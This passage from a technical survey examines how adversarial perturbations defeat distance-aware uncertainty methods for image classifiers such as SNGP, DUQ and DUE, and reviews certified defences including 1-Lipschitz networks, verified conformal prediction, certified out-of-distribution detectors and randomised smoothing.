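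In practice, the limits can be even looser. The SNGP paper sets $c$ to 6 for its image classifier, a WideResNet, because smaller values hurt accuracy. With $c$ above 1, the argument gives no lower limit, and the upper limit is too large to be useful. This WideResNet has 12 blocks with two convolutions each, so $g$ can magnify a difference 36-fold in every block, and the limit for the whole network exceeds $10^{18}$.

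For the language model BERT, the paper constrains only one layer, near the output, with $c = 0.95$, on the grounds that BERT's earlier training already makes it preserve distances. The paper acknowledges that, given the loose setting for convolutions, spectral normalisation may work for a different reason than the theory gives.

### The radius within which a detector is safe

A valid Lipschitz constant $M$ for the feature map gives a radius within which no attack can fool a distance detector. The Mahalanobis distance divides each movement of the features by the standard deviation in that direction, so it changes fastest along the direction with the smallest variance $v$. Moving the features by a length $s$ therefore changes the distance by at most $s/\sqrt v$. An input perturbation of length $r$ moves the features by at most $Mr$, so it changes the distance by at most $Mr/\sqrt v$.

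An image at distance $d$ stays above the threshold $\tau$ as long as this change is smaller than $d-\tau$. The safe radius is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt v\,(d-\tau)}{M}$$

The OOD image in the earlier example is at distance 4. With a threshold of 3, a smallest variance of 0.25 and a Lipschitz constant of 50, its radius is $0.5 \times 1 / 50 = 0.01$.

A typical attack budget is far larger. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.016, about four brightness steps, allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.89 on a CIFAR-10 image. The Lipschitz constant in the example would have to be below about 0.56 to guarantee that this attack fails.

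The safe radius depends as much on the smallest variance as on the Lipschitz constant. The low-variance directions that give the Mahalanobis detector most of its power also make the safe radius small. If the smallest variance in the example were 0.0001 instead of 0.25, the radius would shrink to 0.0002.

Shrinking all the features equally does not protect a Mahalanobis detector, or a fitted density as in DDU. If the features were ten times smaller, the Lipschitz constant would fall from 50 to 5, but the standard deviation would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.05, and the radius would still be 0.01. To protect these detectors, a constraint has to reduce the effect of perturbations more than it reduces the natural spread of the features. The scale of the features does matter for a kernel with a fixed width, provided that no later step undoes the shrinking.

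### An attack on SNGP, DUQ and DUE

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) evaluated three distance-aware methods in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained models on CIFAR-10, tested them on images of house numbers from SVHN, and counted an image as rejected if the model's confidence in its top label was below 0.9. A good model should reject nearly all the house numbers.

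Their white-box attack is a form of PGD. At each step, the attacker finds the model's current top label and changes the image to raise the confidence in it. Because the attacker doesn't need a particular label, it can take the shortest route to high confidence. In one example, a DUE model classified a photographed digit 4 as an airplane with about 50% confidence, which rose to more than 90% after the attack.

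The attack took ten steps against the distance-aware methods. Against ensembles it took only one, so the ensembles faced a weaker attack. Zeng and colleagues do not name the norm for their budgets, but the form of the steps suggests $\ell_\infty$. The table shows the share of house numbers that each model rejected:

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.016 | Budget 0.031 | Budget 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
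| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Ensemble | 53% | 39% or 43% | 59% | 76% |
| Ensemble trained on attacked images, budget 0.016 | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Ensemble trained on attacked images, budget 0.031 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

(The paper gives two different figures for the ordinary ensemble at a budget of 0.016.)

SNGP lost almost all its ability to reject images of house numbers at the smallest attack budget. DUQ withstood larger attacks, but at a budget of 0.063, or about 16 brightness steps, it accepted nearly everything. DUE seems to have withstood the attack at every budget.

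In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in different fonts. Here DUE did worst:

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 48% | 40% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 44% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
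| Ensemble trained on attacked images, budget 0.1 | 60% | 44% | 40% | 41% |
| Ensemble trained on attacked images, budget 0.2 | 65% | 52% | 47% | 57% |

A model that rejected every image would have a rejection rate of 100%, and Zeng and colleagues do not report how many ordinary images the models rejected at the same threshold. This omission matters most for DUQ, which rejected every unattacked image of a house number.

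They also rescaled the outputs of models that do not produce probabilities to sum to one. DUQ's own uncertainty score is its largest kernel value, and rescaling discards the absolute size of that value. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a kernel value of 0.05 for one class and 0.0005 for each of the other nine. DUQ's score would be low, meaning the image is far from every class, but after rescaling the first class gets 92% and the image counts as accepted. An attacker can therefore succeed in this test without bringing the features close to any centroid.

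### Attacking DUQ's distance directly

In their 2023 experiments, Ledda and colleagues attacked the distance by perturbing an image to move its features closer to the nearest centroid. They tested DUQ with a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 alone and on their mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

DUQ has a weakness when the attacker wants a wrong label as well as low uncertainty. With dropout and ensembles, an attack on the label first raises the uncertainty. In DUQ, however, moving the features towards a wrong centroid eventually changes the label and lowers the uncertainty at the same time.

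On the mixture, even small perturbations of the CIFAR-100 images made DUQ's uncertainty less useful for deciding what to reject, but larger ones did not make it useless. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may place OOD images so far from the centroids that an attacker has trouble bringing them close.

A simpler explanation is that the attack's ten short steps were probably too few to use up the larger budgets. The same researchers used 150 steps, each twice as long, against dropout and ensembles. The attack by Zeng and colleagues did become much more effective against DUQ as the budget grew, although they measured a different score. DUQ would therefore probably not have withstood a longer attack on its distance.

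### Why the protection was so weak

Loose upper limits could plausibly explain SNGP's collapse. SNGP uses a high value of $c$ and leaves its batch-normalisation layers unconstrained. These layers divide each input channel by its standard deviation and multiply the result by a learned number. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that such layers in trained residual networks have Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, and that 95% of the channels have a constant above 1.

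Batch normalisation can undo spectral normalisation. If spectral normalisation halves a convolution's weights, the outputs and their standard deviation also halve, and a batch-normalisation layer that follows directly restores the original size. DUE constrains batch-normalisation layers too, which might explain why it rejected far more attacked house numbers than SNGP. This difference does not explain why DUE did worse on letters. For the letters, Zeng and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network whose standard form has neither batch normalisation nor residual connections, so the argument for a lower limit does not apply to it.

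DUQ's penalty has a different problem, which is that it applies only to the training images. Training minimises the average penalty, so some of these images can still have long gradients if most do not. The attacker starts from an image of a house number, where the penalty was never applied, and looks for the direction in which the uncertainty falls fastest. Even if the gradient had exactly the right length at the starting point, its length could be very different a few steps later.

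SNGP's output layer further loosens the smoothness constraint. Before the Gaussian process, SNGP applies layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features to a standard spread and so enlarges them again if the constrained layers have shrunk them. The Gaussian process then applies a fixed set of random wave functions to the features and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the results. Spectral normalisation does not cover these weights, and the SNGP paper sets the penalty on their size to zero.

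The size of these weights matters because confidence is sensitive to the logits. With ten classes, if nine logits are equal, increasing the tenth by 2.2 can raise the confidence from 50% to 90%. If the weight vector for that class has length 22, a shift of 0.1 in the waves is enough to do this.

Because SNGP uses a fixed number of random waves, its variance also shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, even far from any training data. In a one-dimensional example, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP was very uncertain between two groups of training points when it had 1,000 points, but hardly uncertain there when it had a million. DUE, which uses a different approximation, stayed uncertain in both cases. If the same happened to the CIFAR-10 model, SNGP would have had little variance left to lower its confidence. That would not explain why DUE did worse on letters.

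DUE's apparent resistance on house numbers may come from a failed attack. Its rejection rate was 80% at a budget of 0.031 and 82% at 0.063. A score that improves with the budget suggests that the attack's search was poor, as with PostNet on the motor measurements. DUE computes its probabilities by random sampling, so the attacker's gradients contain noise, and ten steps may have been too few to average it out. The attack had some effect, since the model's average entropy fell slightly with each increase in the budget, but too few images crossed the threshold of 0.9.

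The same reasoning applies to the ordinary ensemble, which rejected more house-number images as the attack budget grew. A single long step probably overshot the region of high confidence, so neither result is good evidence of robustness.

Zeng and colleagues compared complete methods that differ in their constraints, output layers and training. Their results show that these constraints do not make a model safe, but not whether they give any protection, because a version of SNGP without spectral normalisation might have been just as easy to attack, or easier. To test this, researchers would have to attack the same model with and without its constraint, using many steps and several starting points.

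### Whether the constraint matters without an attacker

The SNGP paper reports results for ordinary OOD detection with spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process output layer, separately and together. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD images, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.1 for an ordinary network, 97.4 with spectral normalisation alone, 97.6 with the Gaussian process alone and 99.0 with both. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped by itself, but the two together raised the score from 88.2 to 92.3. Spectral normalisation therefore seems useful for unaltered images, at least in combination with a distance-based output layer.

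Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the Lipschitz constraint in several methods and found no sign that a stronger constraint improved OOD detection. They suggest that the constraint preserves the wrong distance, because the $\ell_2$ distance between two images is a poor measure of how different their contents are. Strength did matter for MIR, a single-pass method that trains the features to permit reconstruction of the image. A stronger setting improved detection on handwritten digits but worsened it in some of the other experiments.

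Their results also show how much training matters. DDU distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 69.0%, compared with 83.1% for softmax entropy, while Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 97.9% for DDU on the same pair. The networks differed in size and quality, and Postels and colleagues' networks classified only about 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites their work for the warning that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

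Good behaviour under random noise also does not carry over to more realistic changes. When Postels and colleagues added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images, SNGP's uncertainty ranked predictions by quality almost as well as dropout's, scoring 64.6 against 65.5 on the scale where random ranking scores 0. In the simulated street scenes, dropout scored about 25 points higher than SNGP at sunset and also did better when the weather changed. A sunset alters nearly every pixel by a large amount but leaves the cars and roads where they were. A limit on how fast features change with pixel values does not determine how much a network's uncertainty should rise in such a scene.

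## Guarantees computed from the network's weights

A Lipschitz constant rules out attacks only if it is low enough, and the upper bound for SNGP's image classifier exceeded $10^{18}$. One remedy is to build a network whose constant is at most 1. Another is to compute, layer by layer, the range of outputs that a trained network can produce under the permitted changes to an image. Both approaches yield certificates, but for photographs most have covered only tiny changes or given weak guarantees.

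### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the spectral norms of its layers, but the result can be far too high. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate of its input and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 9. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*), so it is infeasible for large networks.

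With orthogonal layers, the product is much closer to the true value. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1, and no layer shrinks what another has stretched. Spectral normalisation, by contrast, limits only the largest stretch factor and lets the others fall well below it. During training, the software stores unconstrained numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix at every step. In a small test by Massena and colleagues, this added 10% or 20% to the training time, depending on how many images the network processed at once. Once trained, the network has ordinary weights and runs at normal speed.

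The functions between the layers also affect how tight the bound is. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it removes differences between negative values, such as −3 and −3.2. After many layers, the network may respond much more weakly than its bound allows. For ImageNet, Massena and colleagues use GroupSort2, which divides the activations into pairs and sorts each pair. It turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and (3.2, 1) into (1, 3.2), which preserves the difference of 0.2. GroupSort2 is still nonlinear because the input determines which pairs are swapped.

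Residual blocks also need adjusting, because the usual sum $x + g(x)$ can double the distance between two inputs when $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Replacing the sum with a weighted average $a\,x + (1-a)\,g(x)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, prevents any increase. The last layer then limits each logit separately, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves each logit by at most $\epsilon$.

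### Correcting conformal scores for the worst case

Massena and colleagues use these networks to restore the coverage of conformal prediction, in a method they call lip-rcp. Let $L_n$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network and $L_s$ that of the function that turns its logits into a nonconformity score. Then for every label $y$ and every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget,

$$|S(x+\delta,y) - S(x,y)| \le L_n L_s\,\epsilon$$

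The robust prediction set subtracts this largest possible shift from every score before applying the usual threshold:

$$C_\epsilon(x) = \{\,y : S(x,y) - L_n L_s\,\epsilon \le \hat q\,\}$$

On a clean image, the true label's score is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. An attacker can raise that score by at most $L_n L_s\,\epsilon$, and the correction subtracts the same amount, so the corrected score is no higher than the clean one. Therefore, if the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, the robust set for the attacked image contains it too.

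The score itself comes from a sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, applied to each logit separately:

$$S(x,y) = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{z_y - b}{T}\right)$$

The user chooses the offset $b$ and the temperature $T$. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so $L_s = 1/(4T)$. With $L_n = 1$, $T = 0.05$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.03, the largest shift is $0.03/0.2 = 0.15$.

Suppose the threshold is 0.48 and an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat:

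| Label | Clean score | Score under attack | Attacked score minus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Fox | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The ordinary set is {cat} before the attack and {dog} after it. The robust set for the attacked image is {cat, dog}, which contains the true label. For the clean image, the corrected scores are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75, so the robust set is again {cat, dog}. The user gets the extra label even without an attack, because subtracting 0.15 from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.63.

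The sigmoid's shape gives a slightly better bound with no extra computation. The curve is steepest in the middle and flatter towards the ends, so scores near 0 or 1 cannot move by the full 0.15. Raising the attacked fox logit by 0.03, the maximum possible, lowers its score only from 0.88 to 0.80.

Softmax scores work less well here than sigmoid scores because each softmax probability depends on all the logits, so the worst-case calculation has to allow for an attacker who raises one logit and lowers all the others at once. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.03, robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with softmax and 1.72 with sigmoid. For unprotected sets on another network, softmax was slightly better, with 1.09 labels against 1.14.

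The same limit on score changes protects against perturbed calibration images. If an attacker may have altered up to $k$ of them, the defender can compute how far those changes could have moved the threshold. With 4,750 CIFAR-10 calibration images and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, allowing for 50 altered images increased the average prediction set from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

### A hundred labels out of a thousand

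On ImageNet, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.02 and a 90% coverage target, lip-rcp took 0.012 seconds per image and produced sets of 111 labels on average. The sets contained the true label 97.4% of the time, presumably on unaltered images. CAS, which averages the score over noisy copies of the image, took 7.9 seconds per image and listed all 1,000 labels every time.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of lip-rcp. CAS ran on a ResNet50 with standard training and used a default noise level, untuned for the task. When Massena and colleagues tested both methods on the same 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.03, the sets averaged 1.89 labels for lip-rcp and 2.30 for CAS. lip-rcp was still much faster, taking 10 seconds per run compared with 2,615 for CAS.

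A set of 111 labels, the average size, rules out 889 others. That could help a person who only needs to know whether a particular class is still possible, but it is of little use to a system that acts when a single label remains. More than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a set of this size might narrow a photograph down only to "dog".

The budget is also very small. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, an attacker who must submit an ordinary image file can change only 26 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each, or a single value by five steps. In the experiments of Gendler and colleagues, the attack that reduced ordinary ImageNet coverage to 38% had a budget of 0.25, more than 12 times as large.

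Lip-rcp directly covers only $\ell_2$ perturbations. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to about 1.7. With the temperature from the cat example, the bound on the score shift would be 8.7. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 or more puts every label in the prediction set.

Ordinary networks run into the same problem. With a Lipschitz bound of 1,000, the shift in the example would be 150 instead of 0.15. Lip-rcp therefore needs a specially trained network in practice, although the formula applies to any network with a known Lipschitz constant. Attention-based networks, such as transformers, generally have no finite constant. The special training can also reduce accuracy. In the poisoning experiment, the 1-Lipschitz network classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 90% for the residual network that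 Gendler and colleagues attacked.

### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

Someone who prefers small, ordinary sets can instead measure how low the coverage of those sets might fall. Massena and colleagues do this with a separate set of labelled images. A true label is safe if its score plus the largest shift is at or below the threshold. The cat in the example is not safe, because $0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55$ is above 0.48. The share of images with a safe true label estimates a lower limit on coverage under attack. Repeating the calculation with the shift subtracted rather than added gives an upper limit.

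The audit also has to allow for the chance that the evaluation images are unusually easy, so it guarantees only the lowest coverage that could plausibly have produced the observed number of safe labels. Massena and colleagues set the overall probability of a wrong result to 0.0001 and used 5,000 evaluation images for CIFAR-10. With these settings, if 80% of the labels were safe at some budget, the guaranteed coverage would be about 77%.

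These limits hold for all budgets at once, so the user does not have to guess how strong the attacker is. Each budget tested separately adds another chance of error, but worst-case coverage can only fall as the budget grows, so a finite number of budgets is enough. For $m$ evaluation images, the error needs to be controlled at only $m-1$ budgets, chosen so that worst-case coverage drops by about $1/m$ from one to the next. At any budget in between, the estimate can be off by at most another $1/m$. The proof in the appendix includes this extra margin, but the theorem in the main text omits it. With 5,000 images, the margin is only 0.02 percentage points.

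The audit applies to the threshold the user has, whereas the usual conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. On CIFAR-10, the audit's limits were less pessimistic for a 1-Lipschitz network than for an ordinary network whose bounds came from a verification program. The two cases differ in both the network and the way the bounds were computed.

While developing the audit, Massena and colleagues found an error in earlier bounds on the coverage of ordinary sets under attack. Gendler and colleagues had computed their bound from the calibration data that also set the threshold. Their proof relied on a result that holds only for a coverage level fixed in advance, but their level varied with the data. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the error.

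The problem resembles overfitting. In the earlier example with nine calibration images, the threshold is set so that eight of the nine true labels score no higher than it. Estimating coverage from those same images therefore gives 89%, but coverage on new images averages only 80%. Using separate data for evaluation avoids this bias.

### Following intervals through a trained network

Bound propagation does not need a 1-Lipschitz network. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget and computes the range that each activation can then take, layer after layer. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, every activation has a lower limit $\underline z$ and an upper limit $\bar z$. For a layer with weights $W$, offsets $b$ and an increasing activation function $\sigma$,

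$$\bar z_{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W^{+}\bar z + W^{-}\underline z + b\right), \qquad \underline z_{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W^{+}\underline z + W^{-}\bar z + b\right)$$

Here $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. To find an activation's upper limit, the calculation multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits.

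Suppose two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A layer computes their sum, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference $x_1 - x_2$, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, or between 0 and 0.2 after a ReLU. If the output is the sum minus the difference after the ReLU, combining the two ranges gives 0.6 to 1.2, while the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. An output of 0.6 would require the lowest sum and the highest difference at once, but the sum is lowest only when both pixels are 0.4, which makes the difference zero.

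The computed range always contains the true range, but the overestimate can grow with every layer until the computed range is too wide to be useful. More precise methods, such as CROWN, use bounds that are linear in the inputs, which preserves some of the dependencies between activations. Other methods compute the exact range but are too slow for large networks.

### Prediction sets from verified scores

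*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these ranges to enlarge prediction sets. Its method, VRCP, has two variants. The test-time variant computes the lowest score each label could have for any image within the budget of the incoming one, and includes the label if that score is no higher than the threshold. The clean image lies within the budget of the attacked one, so the true label's lowest score cannot exceed its clean score.

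In the calibration-time variant, the program computes the highest score that an attack could give the true label of each calibration image, and the user sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. A new image then needs only an ordinary forward pass. An attacked image's true-label score is no higher than the worst-case score of the original image. That worst-case score is exchangeable with those from calibration, so the usual ranking argument gives the target coverage.

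The two variants would produce identical sets in lip-rcp because the limit is the same for every image. VRCP computes separate limits for each image, so its variants differ. The test-time variant is slower but lets the user choose a new budget for each image, while the calibration-time variant fixes the budget beforehand.

Jeary and colleagues tested both variants with a 90% target and 100 steps of PGD, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets. Each cell gives the coverage under attack and the average number of labels:

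| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| VRCP, test-time | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
| VRCP, calibration-time | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

VRCP restored coverage, but PGD had reduced it only slightly. Under attack, the coverage of ordinary prediction sets was at most 2.2 percentage points below the 90% target. VRCP's sets were roughly two to three and a half times as large. A stronger attack might have reduced coverage more, but the coverage of VRCP's sets was far enough above 90% to suggest that they were larger than necessary.

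VRCP also works under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of a brightness step), the test-time variant raised coverage under attack from 87.2% to 94.7% and increased the average prediction set size from 1.7 to 2.3 labels.

The method can also protect numerical predictions, where the set is an interval. Jeary and colleagues predicted the total reward simulated agents would earn in simple games, and perturbed the description of the starting position. In a game with an adversary, a budget of 0.04 cut ordinary coverage to 74.5%. The calibration-time variant reached 96.6% with intervals about 1.6 times as long. The certificate was more useful here than in the image tests because the attack substantially reduced coverage.

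Scale is the main obstacle. The image classifiers had at most four convolutional layers, and their accuracy on clean test images was 77% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on Tiny ImageNet. A refined version of CROWN took half a second per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. Massena and colleagues could not apply VRCP to ImageNet, and CROWN ran out of memory on their 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million weights.

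### Certified confidence around unfamiliar images

Bound propagation can also certify an OOD detector that uses softmax confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on the difference $z_k - z_l$ between each pair of logits. For every perturbation within the budget, the highest class probability then satisfies

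$$\max_k p_k(x+\delta) \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} \exp(-u_{kl})}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%. The limits on logit differences computed for an ordinary network are far too loose to guarantee low confidence, so Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the network to make them small. Their method, GOOD, penalizes the largest logit difference that an attack could cause around each of many OOD training images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, it guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence would stay below 22.7% under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps.

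Replacing the confidence in each OOD test image with its upper limit also gives a guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within the budget. GOOD did very well on a network trained to read house numbers, with a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs under a budget of 0.03, and an accuracy of 96.3%.

CIFAR-10 was harder to handle. A network trained with the guarantee penalty on all OOD training images had a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% against CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 0.01, but only 70.0% without an attack. Some of the supposed OOD training images showed CIFAR-10 classes, so the penalty also lowered confidence in ordinary images. Applying it only to the easiest 80% of the OOD images raised the AUROC without an attack to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed value to 42.3%. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly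 on OOD images, scored 92.4% without an attack and 11.0% under attack.

GOOD's bounds are tight only for fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tried GOOD on CIFAR-100 and got accuracies below 25%.

#### A certified gatekeeper for an ordinary classifier

Their own method, ProoD, gives the job of certification to a small second network that only distinguishes ordinary images from OOD ones. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that this network assigns to "ordinary", and $p_y(x)$ the main classifier's probability for class $y$. The combined probability is

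$$\hat p_y(x) = r(x)\,p_y(x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

When $r(x)$ is low, all $K$ classes get nearly equal probabilities whatever the classifier's output. Even if an attack drives the classifier to full confidence, the combined confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the highest value that $r$ can take within the budget. With ten classes and $\bar r = 0.2$, the limit is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. The main classifier needs no certificate, so it can have any architecture. Both networks run once per image, and the second has only five layers plus pooling.

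Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals:

| Training data | OOD images | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.99% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.16% | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
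| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 97.25% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 97.25% | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Meinke and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy and ordinary detection performance of outlier exposure, whose AUROC fell below 1% under attack in all four cases. But a guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is barely better than guessing, and one of 19.7% means an attacker can make most house numbers look more familiar to the network than real CIFAR-100 images. The attacks came within a percentage point of the guarantees in the table, so raising them much would require a more robust network rather than a better proof technique.

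When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, neither ProoD nor any competing method could give a useful upper limit on the share of attacked OOD images that would also be accepted.

Even so, the certificates have an advantage over defences that researchers have tested only with attacks. ACET trains a network on attacked OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.0% for it on attacked house numbers, but Meinke and colleagues measured 4.6% after retraining it with a different architecture and other OOD images. They found that the training sometimes produced almost no robustness. ACET networks are also hard to test because their confidence can be completely flat around an OOD image. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if a successful perturbation exists.

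ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far outside the normal range of pixel values, where ordinary ReLU networks tend towards full confidence. The second network's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU activations feeding it are never negative. As an input moves ever further away, these activations normally grow, which drives $r(x)$ towards zero and the class probabilities towards $1/K$.

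ProoD does not protect ordinary images, so an attacker can still change their predicted labels or lower the network's confidence in them. The method also needs a suitable collection of OOD images for training.

### Distance to the edge of the data

A 1-Lipschitz network can provide a certified detector without such a collection. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network using only normal data and points that the training procedure generates outside that data. The network's output approximates the signed distance to the edge of the region that the normal data occupy, positive inside and negative outside.

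The output gives a safe radius. If an image scores −0.8 and the detector flags everything below zero, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.8 can make the image pass, because the score cannot rise by more than the perturbation's length. This holds even if the network has learned the distance badly, but such a network can give an OOD image a positive score, and the detector then misses it without any attack. The distance is measured between pixel values, so an unfamiliar object in a photograph that otherwise resembles the training images may lie close to the edge and have a small safe radius.

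## Guarantees from adding random noise

Certificates computed from a network's weights need a small network or one built to have a low Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing works for any network because it averages the output over random noise added to the input, and this average changes slowly as the input changes. Most smoothing methods run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, but one from 2025 runs it only once.

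### Why an average over noise changes slowly

Consider a nonconformity score $S$ that always lies between 0 and 1. To smooth it, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, compute the score of the noisy image, and average over all possible draws of the noise $v$:

$$\bar S(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[S(x+v,\,y)\right]$$

Adding random noise to an image produces a distribution of noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts this distribution, but if the shift is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions mostly overlap. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and a shift with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.125, the overlap is about 80%. Only the other 20% can change the average score, so the average moves by at most about 0.20, however sharply the score itself changes between nearby images.

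A more precise limit depends on the average's starting value, $p$. Among score functions with that average, the one whose average rises most under a shift of length $\epsilon$ equals 1 at the points that the shifted cloud reaches much more often than the original cloud, and 0 everywhere else. For Gaussian noise, these points lie beyond a plane perpendicular to the shift.

Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie beyond the plane, the plane must be at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image in the direction of the shift. The shift reduces this distance by $\epsilon$, so the share beyond the plane rises to

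$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

No other score function rises further, and the same argument limits how far the average can fall. Applying the inverse normal transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averages before and after the shift gives a simple rule for every network:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x+\delta,y)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x,y)\big)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

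With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.6.

### RSCP and its allowance for attack

Gendler and colleagues used this rule to develop randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which is meant to keep coverage from collapsing under attack. RSCP uses $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S)$ as the nonconformity score and adds $\epsilon/\sigma$ to the threshold. The coverage proof is the same as for lip-rcp, with $\epsilon/\sigma$ in place of the bound from the network's Lipschitz constant.

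With $\epsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the allowance $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5. If a label has a smoothed score of 0.60, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.60)$ is 0.25, and subtracting the allowance gives $\Phi(-0.25)$, which is 0.40. An attacker may have raised the score from 0.40, so RSCP has to treat the label as if it scored 0.40. If the threshold is 0.48, the label enters the set. The allowance changes the score less near the ends of the scale, where 0.98 becomes 0.94.

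More noise reduces the allowance but obscures more of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 corresponds to 64 brightness steps. Gendler and colleagues found that setting $\sigma$ to twice the attack budget worked well. They also trained their networks on noisy images, because a network that performs poorly on them produces large prediction sets. This training often reduces accuracy on clean images.

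Under attack, smoothing with the ordinary threshold gave coverage of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet, compared with 27% to 38% for unsmoothed sets. Some of this gain may come from training on noisy images. With the raised threshold, coverage was slightly above the 90% target.

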